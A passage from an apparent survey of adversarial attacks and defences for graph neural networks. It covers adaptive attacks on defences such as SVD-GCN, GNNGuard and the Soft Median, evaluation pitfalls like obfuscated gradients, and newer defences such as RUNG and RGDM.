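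They also proved that, under their definition, a model doesn't have to give up accuracy to become robust. The best possible classifier has the lowest error on a newly added node, and it has no adversarial or over-robust examples because the definitions compare each model with this same classifier. The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent this classifier, and it is an open question whether common GNNs are. Still, the theorem suggests that the loss of clean accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiments with larger training budgets was not inevitable. The GCN may not have been flexible enough, or the attacks may have included changes that should have altered the prediction.

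Half of a node's degree is a cautious limit by this standard, but it doesn't guarantee that the node's links will still favour its own class. In the formula above, a node with four links to its own class still has a surplus of two after gaining two false links. If one of the four original links went to the other class, the surplus would be zero and the node's classification would depend on its features alone. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear method for choosing the local budget and leave the choice to people who know the application.

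### Does it work for graph transformers?

If adversarial training works because the model is flexible, it should help graph transformers even more. In these models, every node can exchange information with every other, and the network learns how much attention to give each pair. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Graphormer, which uses the graph by adding a learned vector to each node's features according to the node's degree, and a learned number to each pair's attention score according to the length of the shortest path between the two nodes.

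Node degrees and path lengths are whole numbers, so the usual gradient attacks don't work. Foth and colleagues made them continuous by interpolation. A node with a fractional degree of 2.3 gets 70% of the vector for degree 2 and 30% of the vector for degree 3. For path lengths, they give an edge with a value of 0.25 a length of 1/0.25 = 4, so an edge with a value near zero rarely creates a shortcut. When every edge is either fully present or absent, the model's output is the same as without these changes.

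In the main tests, models classified whole graphs instead of nodes. Each graph was a tree of retweets of one news story, and the model had to decide whether the story was fake. The attacker could add real users from other trees as extra retweeters. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the attack lowered Graphormer's accuracy from 98% to 38% on Gossipcop (celebrity news) and from 92% to about 67% on Politifact (political news). A Gossipcop tree has 58 nodes on average, so this budget allows only five or six extra retweets. The robustness of other transformers varied widely. On Politifact, the same budget lowered GRIT's accuracy from 98% to 34.5%, but SAN's only from 86% to about 77%. An undefended GCN was often more robust than the transformers.

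Graphormer was less robust than the GCN before adversarial training and more robust after it. Foth and colleagues trained both models with budgets of 5% to 15%. They report that the GCN benefited little, while Graphormer became far more robust and surpassed it "by a large margin" on both datasets. They show the results only as curves, without exact figures. The finding is consistent with the comparison between GPRGNN and the GCN, although it comes from a different task and from only 50 test graphs per dataset.

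The training takes a lot of computation. To save time, it uses each batch of graphs four to six times in a row, each time strengthening the attack and updating the model. It still needs at least $2|B|$ times as many model evaluations as normal training, where $|B|$ is the number of graphs in a batch, or at least 64 times as many for a batch of 32. It also has to recalculate the path lengths after every change to a graph. Most graph transformers compare all pairs of nodes, so the computation they need grows with the square of the number of nodes, which rules out this kind of training on a graph as large as arXiv.

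## How is an attack adapted to a particular defence?

Most of the good results for preprocessing defences come from tests against transfer attacks, which are usually computed on an undefended GCN. Such an attack tests the defence on only one graph per budget, and often an easy one. On citation graphs, it mostly links papers with few words in common, and a similarity filter deletes those edges. An attack computed on an undefended GCN isn't designed to get past the filter by linking papers that share a word but differ in topic. Mujkanovic and colleagues write that transfer attacks show only how well a defence suppresses "a narrow subset of input perturbations".

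An adaptive attack searches for harmful changes with the defence in place. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that hardly any paper proposing a graph defence had tried one, and named the papers on SVD-GCN and the Soft Median as exceptions. Some papers say only that they used PGD, which in practice means running PGD on a GCN and transferring the resulting changes to the defended model. Transfer attacks are still informative about real adversaries, who rarely know the defence, but they are weak evidence about the worst case.

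### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had the same problem a few years earlier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that had appeared at one conference and whose designers had claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that harmful changes to the image still existed but gradient attacks could not find them. Athalye and colleagues used better attacks to defeat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

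A defence can hide gradients without being robust. Suppose a defender rounds a model's final scores to three decimal places. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the scores unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the predictions are practically the same as the original model's, so nearly every change that fooled that model still works. An attacker can find these changes by leaving out the rounding during the search, or by making larger changes and comparing the scores.

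Gradients can also become useless because the defence is random, or because it repeats a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. For a random defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. For a preprocessing step $g$ that has no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues run the step as usual but replace its derivative with that of a similar, smooth function. If $g$ changes its input only slightly, the simplest replacement is the identity, which gives

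$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker repairs the input $\hat x$ with the defence, computes the gradient of the plain classifier $f$ at the repaired input, and uses this gradient to change the original input.

By 2020, the designers of nearly every new image defence ran their own adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of these defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them, using only known techniques. Many of the designers' tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

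One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to hide gradients. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so even a tiny change to the image switches outputs on or off and makes the loss jump. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The original evaluation had included transfer attacks, but they note that even the best of these usually succeed less than half the time. Transfer attacks therefore can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

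### Six steps for graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues turned these lessons into a method for graph defences:

1. Understand how the defence works.
2. Probe it for obvious weaknesses with simple attacks.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model.
4. Repair gradients that are missing or unstable.
5. Choose a loss that measures the attack's success.
6. Tune the attack's settings.

An attacker who understands a defence can often see its weakness. Many designers studied the edges added by a single attack, usually Nettack, found a property that distinguished them, and built a filter for it. An attacker can avoid such a filter by searching only among edges that lack this property.

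To probe a defence, the attacker can reuse graphs from attacks on similar models or run a search that needs no gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues' greedy brute-force attack on a single node tries every edge flip at the target or one of its neighbours, runs the defended model each time, and keeps the most harmful flip. It repeats this until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. On their version of Cora-ML, which has 2,485 nodes, attacking a target with four neighbours means testing over 12,000 flips for the first change alone. The attack is slow, but hiding gradients does not prevent it, and it was often the strongest of their local attacks.

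Graphs reused from attacks on other models can show that a defence fails, but they are a weak substitute for a new attack designed for that defence. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested each of their global attacks on the models the others were designed for, the attack designed for a given model was the most harmful in 15 of 16 cases.

An attacker can start with the fast gradient attack (FGA), which computes one gradient and flips all the highest-ranked edges at once. It is usually weak, but it runs quickly, so the attacker can use it to check whether the gradients are usable before moving on to PGD.

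If the gradients are unusable, the attacker can change a setting that makes them unstable, replace the part of the defence causing the problem with a smooth approximation, or remove that part. The attacker makes these changes only while searching for an attack. The final test uses the complete defence, so any graph within the budget that defeats it is a valid counterexample, however the attacker found it.

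Tuning can greatly affect the results. Training Metattack's surrogate with the popular optimiser Adam nearly always gave a weaker attack than training it with plain gradient descent. With Adam, Metattack did worse than reusing the graph from an evasion attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tuned the defences and the baseline GCN to improve robustness to adaptive attacks without lowering clean accuracy, so that a defence would not fail just because of poor default settings.

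### Attacking the training process with Meta-PGD

For poisoning, the attacker needs to know how a changed edge affects the trained model. Metattack estimates this by differentiating through the training, but it adds one flip at a time and builds on its earlier choices. Meta-PGD, which Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced, keeps Metattack's gradient and replaces the greedy choice with PGD's fractional changes. It stores the changes in a matrix $P$, with positive values for added edges and negative values for removed ones, and repeats the update

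$$P \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big(P + \alpha\,\nabla_P\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(P)}(A+P,X),\,y\big)\Big), \qquad \theta(P) = \text{train}(A+P,X,y).$$

In each round, the attack trains a model on the current graph $A+P$ and measures the trained model's attack loss. It works backwards through the training steps to find how each entry of $P$ affected that loss. It then moves $P$ in the harmful direction with step size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\Delta$ brings the changes back within the budget. After the last round, it samples whole edges as PGD does, drawing 100 sets that respect the budget.

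In ordinary PGD, the parameters $\theta$ are fixed, so the gradient includes only an edge's direct effect on the predictions. In Meta-PGD, it also includes the edge's effect on what the model learns. Because the changes stay fractional until the end, an edge that looked harmful in an early round can lose its weight later. The search sometimes got stuck when it started from $P = 0$, so Mujkanovic and colleagues also started it from graphs produced by other attacks. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not against every defence.

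### Choosing what to maximise

The attacker wants wrong predictions, but accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so gradient attacks maximise a substitute loss. Let $z_c$ be the model's score for class $c$ before softmax, $p_c$ the resulting probability, and $c^*$ the true class. Three possible losses for a node are

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_{c^*}, \qquad \ell_{\text{margin}} = \max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}, \qquad \ell_{\text{tanh}} = \tanh\Big(\max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big).$$

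The margin is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher score than the true one. Cross-entropy, $\ell_{\text{CE}}$, has no threshold that separates correct from incorrect predictions. For example, a node with probabilities of 0.40 for its true class and 0.30 for each of two others is classified correctly with a cross-entropy of 0.92, while a node with 0.45 for its true class and 0.55 for one other is misclassified with a lower cross-entropy of 0.80. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, so cross-entropy is not consistent. For attacks on a single node, the margin is a good replacement.

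In a global attack, the attacker also has to choose which nodes to use the budget on. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can raise the margin of just one of three nodes by 0.5. The table shows how much each loss would rise.

| Node | Margin before and after | Cross-entropy | Margin | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | −3.0 → −2.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Barely right | −0.2 → 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
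| Already wrong | 3.0 → 3.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Only changing the node that is barely classified correctly lowers accuracy. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would instead change the node that is already misclassified. The plain margin does not favour one node over another. The tanh margin levels off on both sides of the decision boundary, so it rises most for nodes near it.

Geisler and colleagues measured the difference on Cora-ML. When PGD changed 10% of the edges, a GCN's accuracy was 72.0% with cross-entropy, 73.3% with the plain margin and 66.2% with the tanh margin. When 1% of the edges were changed, the tanh margin lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for cross-entropy. The gap at 1% matters because small budgets are the most realistic.

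A more obvious fix is to use cross-entropy but ignore nodes once they are misclassified. This works well for an attack that flips edges permanently, but with PGD it left accuracy at 73.6%, a weaker attack than with ordinary cross-entropy. Once a node is misclassified, the edges responsible no longer gain weight from the gradient, while the budget correction continues to subtract weight from every edge, so the node is soon classified correctly again. The tanh margin still rewards pushing a node a little past the boundary, which prevents many of these reversals.

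The harm an attack does to a GCN does not reliably show how well it tests a defence. The tanh margin loss harms a GCN more than cross-entropy does, but when Geisler and colleagues transferred the same 10% attacks to their Soft Median model with its extra preprocessing, accuracy was 75.8% with the tanh margin and 74.5% with cross-entropy.

An attack that searches without gradients can minimise accuracy directly. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' evolutionary attack, EvA, reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to 78.9% with a 5% budget when its objective was cross-entropy, and to 54.0% when its objective was accuracy. They still needed the tanh margin for attacks on single nodes, where accuracy is either 0 or 1 and doesn't change until the attack succeeds.

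### Adapting the attack to four defences

**Jaccard-GCN** deletes edges between papers with too few words in common, so the attacker considers only edges that the filter would keep. Gradient attacks needed no special change, because an edge that the filter deletes has a gradient of zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues restricted Nettack and the brute-force search to the remaining edges. The first working version took about half an hour. The edges it chose joined nodes of different classes as often as those chosen in attacks on an undefended GCN, so the filter still left misleading neighbours for the attacker to use.

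**SVD-GCN** took about three days. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation (LRA), which removes much of the weight of the edges that Nettack adds. The obvious response is to differentiate through the approximation, but its gradients are very unstable, since a small change to the graph can alter the singular vectors considerably. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead estimated how much of each new edge would survive. Writing $\delta A$ for the attacker's changes, they used

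$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{Q_{ii}+Q_{jj}}{2}, \qquad Q = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Here $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the main eigenvectors of the clean graph, which correspond to the patterns the defence keeps, and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. $Q_{ii}$ is close to 1 if these patterns can represent a change at node $i$ alone, and close to 0 if they can't. The weights $W$ stay fixed during the attack, so the gradient is easy to compute.

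For example, suppose a graph consists of two stars, each with a hub linked to nine leaves, and the defence keeps four patterns. Each hub has $Q_{ii} = 1$ and each leaf has $Q_{ii} = 1/9$. A new link between the hubs gets a weight of 1, a link from one hub to a leaf of the other star gets 0.56, and a link between two leaves gets 0.11. The attack therefore favours links between hubs, and the low-rank step leaves such a link intact. On Cora-ML, the successful attacks on SVD-GCN also joined nodes with very high degrees.

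The weights are only rough estimates. For the false edge between the two triangles in the earlier example, the formula gives 1/3, but the true approximation kept about 0.56. The estimates are good enough for choosing edges, and the final test uses the real decomposition again. Mujkanovic and colleagues also added $\log W$ to Nettack's score and made the brute-force search skip edges with weights below 0.2.

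In their own adaptive test of SVD-GCN, Entezari and colleagues collected Nettack's flips in a matrix, replaced its strongest patterns with those of the clean graph, and added the result to the adjacency matrix. This made fractional changes to edges all over the graph, far exceeding the usual budget, but did less damage than the later attack, which stayed within it.

**GNNGuard** compares nodes inside each layer and removes edges with a similarity below 0.1. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged this step so that the attack still gets gradients for the removed edges. These gradients can be useful because the similarities in later layers depend on the graph, so an edge that is removed now may be kept after other changes to the graph.

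GNNGuard also divides by the sum of the similarities around each node, which fractional edges can make extremely small. The published code treats a sum as zero only if it is below $10^{-6}$. The derivative of $1/s$ is $-1/s^2$, so its magnitude at that limit is $10^{12}$, large enough to overwhelm every other gradient. Raising the limit to $10^{-2}$ during the attack reduces the maximum to $10^4$. The resulting attacks joined nodes with very similar features. They also deleted more edges than attacks on most other models, which makes sense because a similarity filter cannot restore a missing link.

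**ProGNN** needed several adjustments at once, since it learns a new graph and a classifier together:

- The low-rank term is slow to compute and gives no usable gradient for Meta-PGD. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out during the search, which did not weaken the attack.
- Graphs from a PGD attack on one trained ProGNN harmed a newly trained one only if both had started from the same random parameters. They therefore trained several models from different starting points and let each PGD step attack one of them at random.
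- PGD sometimes failed to reach a high loss, so they restarted it from new random points.
- Meta-PGD soon stopped making progress, so they started it from a strong attack on an ordinary GCN.

They report that the attack succeeded only when they combined all of these adjustments. The graphs it produced were then a useful starting point for attacking other defences, including the Soft Median.

An evasion attack usually needs less adaptation against an adversarially trained GNN. After training, the GNN is an ordinary network, so an attacker can use PGD or PR-BCD on it directly, as Xu and colleagues and Gosch and colleagues did in their own tests. Poisoning is much harder because the attacker has to differentiate through a training process that contains an attack in every round. With Xu and colleagues' settings, each poisoning gradient would take 20,000 inner attack steps. Mujkanovic and colleagues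 left adversarial training out of their study partly for this reason.

### When an adaptive attack fails

Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An adaptive attack may fail because no harmful graph exists within the budget or because the search missed one.

Searches miss harmful changes quite often. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked single nodes on Cora-ML with up to ten changes each, the gradient attack PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on only two, so at least 14 of the nodes that withstood PR-BCD were vulnerable. With one change per node, PR-BCD did better than EvA. Giving PR-BCD more steps or larger blocks brought no noticeable improvement, while EvA continued to improve with more computation. An attack may therefore stop improving even when there are more harmful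 changes to find.

Some signs of a poor search are easy to check. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random changes succeed where gradients fail.
- A larger budget does not help.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.

In Gosch and colleagues' GAT results, PR-BCD did less damage than the more restricted LR-BCD, which is a similar sign. The unlimited-budget test can mislead on graphs, because a model that ignores the edges really does withstand any number of edge changes. Passing all five tests does not prove that the attack searched well either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the list as conclusive, because gradients can be hidden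 without producing any of these signs.

Comparisons with an undefended GCN are also uncertain, because the upper bound on robustness that an attack gives is probably closer to the true value for a GCN than for a defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that many researchers have refined attacks for the GCN, whereas a new defence may have faced only one serious attempt. A defence that scores a few points higher than the GCN may just be less well studied.

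## Which defences failed under adaptive attack, and by how much?

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on seven of the 49 defences they had surveyed. All seven were less robust than their designers had reported, and some did worse than a GCN with no defence.

They took one defence from most of their categories, usually the most cited one with public code, and settled on the list before running any experiments. Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and ProGNN repair the graph. GRAND changes the training. GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC change how a layer combines neighbours. (RGCN describes each node by a probability distribution instead of a single list of numbers, and gives less weight to features with a high variance.)

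Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defence on two citation graphs, Cora-ML (5,069 edges) and Citeseer (3,668 edges). They split each graph randomly five times, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They used global and local attacks, both as evasion and as poisoning. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, with degrees from 1 to 25, and could make up to twice as many changes as the target node had edges. For each budget, they kept the most damaging attack.

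For comparison, they also computed attacks on an ordinary GCN and transferred them to each defence. They used Nettack for the local attacks, and for the global attacks they tried several methods and transferred the one that harmed the GCN most. This is probably a harder test than most of the original papers had used.

### Measuring robustness over many budgets

A defence can look good at one budget and poor at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised each curve of accuracy against budget by the area under it. For local attacks they used the whole area, because nearly every target fails before the budget runs out. Under a global attack, accuracy keeps falling even at absurdly large budgets, so the area depends on where one stops. They stopped at the point where throwing the graph away would be the better defence:

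$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a network that uses only the node features, and $b_0$ is the budget at which $c(b)$ falls to $a_{\text{MLP}}$. RAUC, the relative area under the curve, is scaled so that 0% matches the features-only network and 100% means perfect accuracy throughout.

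Suppose the network without a graph has 65% accuracy and the budgets go up to 15%. A perfect classifier would have an area of 35 × 15 = 525 above that 65% baseline. Under transfer attacks, a defence's accuracy falls in a straight line from 85% on the clean graph to 65% at a budget of 15%. Its area is ½ × 20 × 15 = 150, so its RAUC is 150/525, or 29%. An adaptive attack brings the same defence down to 65% with a budget of 9%, which reduces the area to 90 and the RAUC to 17%.

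That is a reduction of 40%, which is also the average Mujkanovic and colleagues found. The difference in accuracy can be fairly small. With 5% of edges changed, the defence in the example has 78% accuracy under the transfer attack and 74% under the adaptive one.

### What happened to the seven defences

Adaptive attacks left areas 40% smaller than transfer attacks did, averaged over the defences and settings, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported.

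SVD-GCN did far worse than the rest. On Cora-ML, global attacks cut its accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in the other. Random guessing among the dataset's seven classes would give about 14%. Mujkanovic and colleagues don't state explicitly which figure belongs to which setting, but the order of their other charts suggests that 24% is for poisoning with 2.5% of edges changed and 9% is for evasion with 5% changed. They suspect that SVD-GCN is unusually sensitive to changes at high-degree nodes.

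Under global attacks, the defended models misclassified nodes of every degree at similar rates. The same was true under local attacks, as long as the budget grew in proportion to the target's degree.

Most of these results appear only as charts, but Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) later gave exact figures for six of the seven defences in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*. They ran PGD directly on each model and also transferred attacks from a GCN. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML under evasion attacks. The global attacks change 10% of the edges, and the local attack makes as many changes as the target has links.

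| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Global, transfer | Global, adaptive | Local, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 2.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7 | 74.1 | 68.3 | 4.7 |
| ProGNN | 85.6 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 4.0 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 78.1 | 70.2 | 14.0 |
| RGCN | 85.7 | 72.7 | 69.1 | 6.0 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 76.4 | 70.7 | 7.3 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 46.7 |
| No graph | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 72.6 |

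Under the transfer attack, every defence beats the GCN, with GNNGuard ahead by 7.5 points. Under the adaptive attack, GNNGuard's lead shrinks to 0.6 points, and Jaccard-GCN and RGCN fall behind the GCN. The Soft Median is still 5.9 points ahead, down from 8.4. ProGNN also keeps most of its lead, which was only 2.2 points under the transfer attack. The local results are much worse. Apart from the Soft Median, no defence in the table classifies more than 14% of the targets correctly, while a network that ignores the links gets 72.6% right.

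### Why GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC held up better

GRAND trains a model to cope with missing information. In each round it deletes all the features of randomly chosen nodes, then averages what is left over neighbourhoods of increasing size:

$$\bar X = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat A^k \hat X,$$

where $\hat X$ holds the remaining features and $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. An ordinary two-layer network classifies each node from its row of $\bar X$. GRAND does this for several random deletions at once and penalises the network when its predictions disagree. The model therefore learns not to depend on any single neighbour, which should also help when one of the neighbours is false. But the random deletions are nothing like a deliberate attack, and the averaging still counts a false neighbour as much as a real one. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML, so its benefit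 also seems to depend on the graph.

Soft-Median-GDC limits the effect of false neighbours by giving less weight to scores far from the median. Suppose a node and its two neighbours all score +1, and an attacker adds two neighbours that score −1. The plain mean drops to 0.2. The median is still +1, so with a weight of $e^{-\text{distance}}$ each false neighbour counts for $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and the weighted mean is 0.83. If the attacker adds two more, the false neighbours are in the majority and the median becomes −1. The genuine scores then get the smaller weight, and the weighted mean is −0.82, further from +1 than the plain mean of −0.14.

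The Soft Median protects a node well until false neighbours outnumber genuine ones, and then fails abruptly. Hou and colleagues' local attacks on Cora-ML show a similar pattern. When the attack budget equalled the target's degree, the Soft Median classified 46.7% of targets correctly. At one and a half times that budget, it classified only 8.0% correctly.

Mujkanovic and colleagues' attacks on Soft-Median-GDC also did more damage than the direct attacks in Geisler and colleagues' own paper.

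### How far the results generalise

Both graphs are small citation networks in which most links join papers of the same class. Researchers developed most of the defences on these two graphs, so robustness could be worse elsewhere. In a single run on the much larger arXiv graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a version of the Jaccard filter based on cosine similarity. The filter gave some protection against a transfer attack, but it did slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive attack.

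None of the seven defences uses adversarial training, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to it. Apart from the effort of attacking such a model, Mujkanovic and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training needs the clean graph. A defender who has only a poisoned graph would train the model to keep its predictions stable around the attacker's version, which might reinforce the attack.

### A ready-made set of attacked graphs

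Mujkanovic and colleagues published the graphs that their attacks produced so that others could run new defences on all of them as a first test. If even one graph within the budget removes a defence's gains, the defence is not robust in the worst case, and nobody needs to design a new attack to show it. The graphs made to attack ProGNN are especially useful because they also harm many other models. For poisoning, combining them with the graphs made to attack RGCN gave close to the strongest test available from any two sets of graphs.

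Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that SVD-GCN would partly pass without the graphs made specifically to attack it. SVD-GCN is vulnerable to added links between hubs, but an attacker targeting another model has little reason to add them, and the other global attacks mostly change links at nodes of below-average degree.

### RUNG: cutting off very different neighbours

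Hou and colleagues wanted to prevent the sudden failure of defences like the Soft Median. They showed that it and two other robust GNNs, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, solve roughly the same problem. Each looks for node representations $f_i$ that are similar across links without straying too far from what the node's own features suggest, $f_i^{(0)}$:

$$\min_F \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} \rho\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|\right) + \lambda \sum_i \left\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\right\|^2.$$

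The first sum runs over the edges, and $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. The function $\rho$ sets the penalty for a difference of size $y$ between linked nodes. A GCN corresponds to $\rho(y) = y^2$ and the three robust models to $\rho(y) = y$. Hou and colleagues' own model, RUNG, uses a penalty that stops growing at a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

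The slope of $\rho$ determines how hard a link pulls its two nodes together. With $\gamma = 2$ the slopes are:

| Difference between the nodes | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, $y^2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Soft Median and similar, $y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RUNG | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In a GCN, a node's most dissimilar neighbours influence it most. With $\rho(y) = y$, every false link has equal influence, so one does little harm but the harm from many adds up. In RUNG, a link between very different nodes has no effect. RUNG repeats this calculation over ten layers, updating the link weights in each.

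Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG with PGD, using its real parameters. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML under global evasion.

| Edges changed | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| Soft Median | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.1 |
| RUNG | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 |

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that RUNG performs about as well as the Soft Median at budgets of 5% and 10%, and that its advantage appears only at larger ones. On the arXiv graph, RUNG's advantage also grows with the budget. Both models had about 65% accuracy with 1% of edges changed, but with 10% changed, RUNG had 61.2% and the Soft Median 50.1%.

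The largest gains came under local attack. With a budget of twice the target's degree, RUNG correctly classified 69.3% of targets on Cora-ML, compared with 8.7% for the Soft Median and none for the GCN. However, the network without a graph got 72.6% right. Under the global attack with 40% of edges changed, RUNG's 65.1% accuracy almost exactly matches that network's. This makes sense because once RUNG has cut most of a node's links, its prediction depends mostly on the node's own features. At large budgets, RUNG therefore mainly limits the harm from the altered graph, but it also loses the graph's benefit.

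A transfer attack also made RUNG look more robust than it is. On Citeseer, an attack computed on a GCN changed 40% of the edges but lowered RUNG's accuracy only from 74.3% to 74.1%. The adaptive attack with the same budget lowered it to 65.3%.

RUNG has no separate repair step, so the attacker in the evasion tests could optimise through the whole defence, which makes these results much stronger evidence than most defences have. The tests still leave a gap, because a link with a weight of zero gives PGD almost no gradient, even if other changes to the graph could make the link count again. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to work around a similar problem in GNNGuard. They also found that greedy brute force usually beat PGD in local attacks, and RUNG's most impressive results are against local PGD.

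RUNG's accuracy barely changed when the local budget doubled from 100% to 200% of the target's degree. By then, RUNG may have been relying on the node features instead of the graph, or the search may have stopped finding stronger attacks. A brute-force attack would help show which. In RUNG's favour, every attack transferred from another model was weaker than the direct one, so there is no sign that its gradients are badly misleading.

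Hou and colleagues also combined RUNG with adversarial training. This raised accuracy on Cora-ML from 75.7% to 79.9% when 10% of edges were changed, and lowered clean accuracy from 84.6% to 84.3%. However, the test appears to be transductive, and Gosch and colleagues had shown that gains in that setting can come from memorising the clean graph.

### RGDM: adding nodes instead of removing edges

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the attacked edges in place and adds new, labelled nodes to the graph. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and links into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs them. While the autoencoder trains, a learned mask drops suspicious edges, and a low-rank penalty limits how much it stores of the finer details, where attacks tend to show up. A diffusion model then generates new lists for each class, and the autoencoder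 turns them into synthetic nodes with links to real ones. An ordinary or robust GNN is then trained on the enlarged graph.

Part of RGDM's effect is dilution. It added 785 edges to Citeseer, so a 25% attack amounted to only 20.6% relative to the larger graph. The extra labelled nodes also raise a GCN's accuracy on unattacked Cora, from 83.5% to 85.2%. After Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, RGDM raised the GCN's accuracy from 47.5% to 61.4%. With SG-GSR, a recent robust GNN, it added only 1.3 points.

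Wang and colleagues then ran two adaptive versions of Metattack, with the same number of changes as the standard attack. In both, the attacker knew the whole method and changed the enlarged graph, including the links of the synthetic nodes. In the second, the attacker also used gradients through the edge mask. The table gives SG-GSR's accuracy without and with RGDM.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard attack | Attack on the enlarged graph | Same, with gradients through the mask |
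|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 → 79.1 | 74.8 → 77.8 | 74.5 → 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 → 75.3 | 69.5 → 73.4 | 69.2 → 72.4 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 → 88.8 | 84.7 → 87.6 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| PubMed | 87.2 → 88.6 | 84.9 → 87.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |

RGDM's benefit is larger under the adaptive attacks than under the standard one on all four graphs. This is suspicious, since an attack adapted to a defence should reduce its benefit. The timing of the attack is a likely explanation. In the standard test, the attacker changes the graph before RGDM learns from it. In the adaptive tests, RGDM generates its nodes first and the attacker changes the result. The generator therefore seems to have worked from a clean graph, where the mask and the low-rank penalty had no false edges to deal with.

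The adaptive tests thus measure whether extra, reliable training nodes make a classifier harder to poison. That is useful, but it is more important to know whether an attacker can change the original graph so that RGDM generates misleading nodes. A real poisoning attacker would tamper with the data the defender collects, and would not normally be able to touch the synthetic nodes, which exist only on the defender's computer.

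The attacker also could not optimise through the whole defence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish gradients through the entire process by which the diffusion model generates nodes. Using gradients through the mask alone reduced RGDM's benefit by roughly a fifth to a quarter, so access to the rest might reduce it further. A full test would take a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to account for how each change affects the generator, and training the autoencoder once took 153 minutes on PubMed. But the difficulty of running this test doesn't necessarily mean that RGDM is robust.

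### GPromptShield: attacks adapted to other defences

*GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a GNN that a defender trains on clean graphs and then freezes. To adapt it to a new graph with only a few labels, the defender learns prompts, which here are lists of numbers added to the node features. If the new graph is poisoned, the defender can learn misleading prompts from it.

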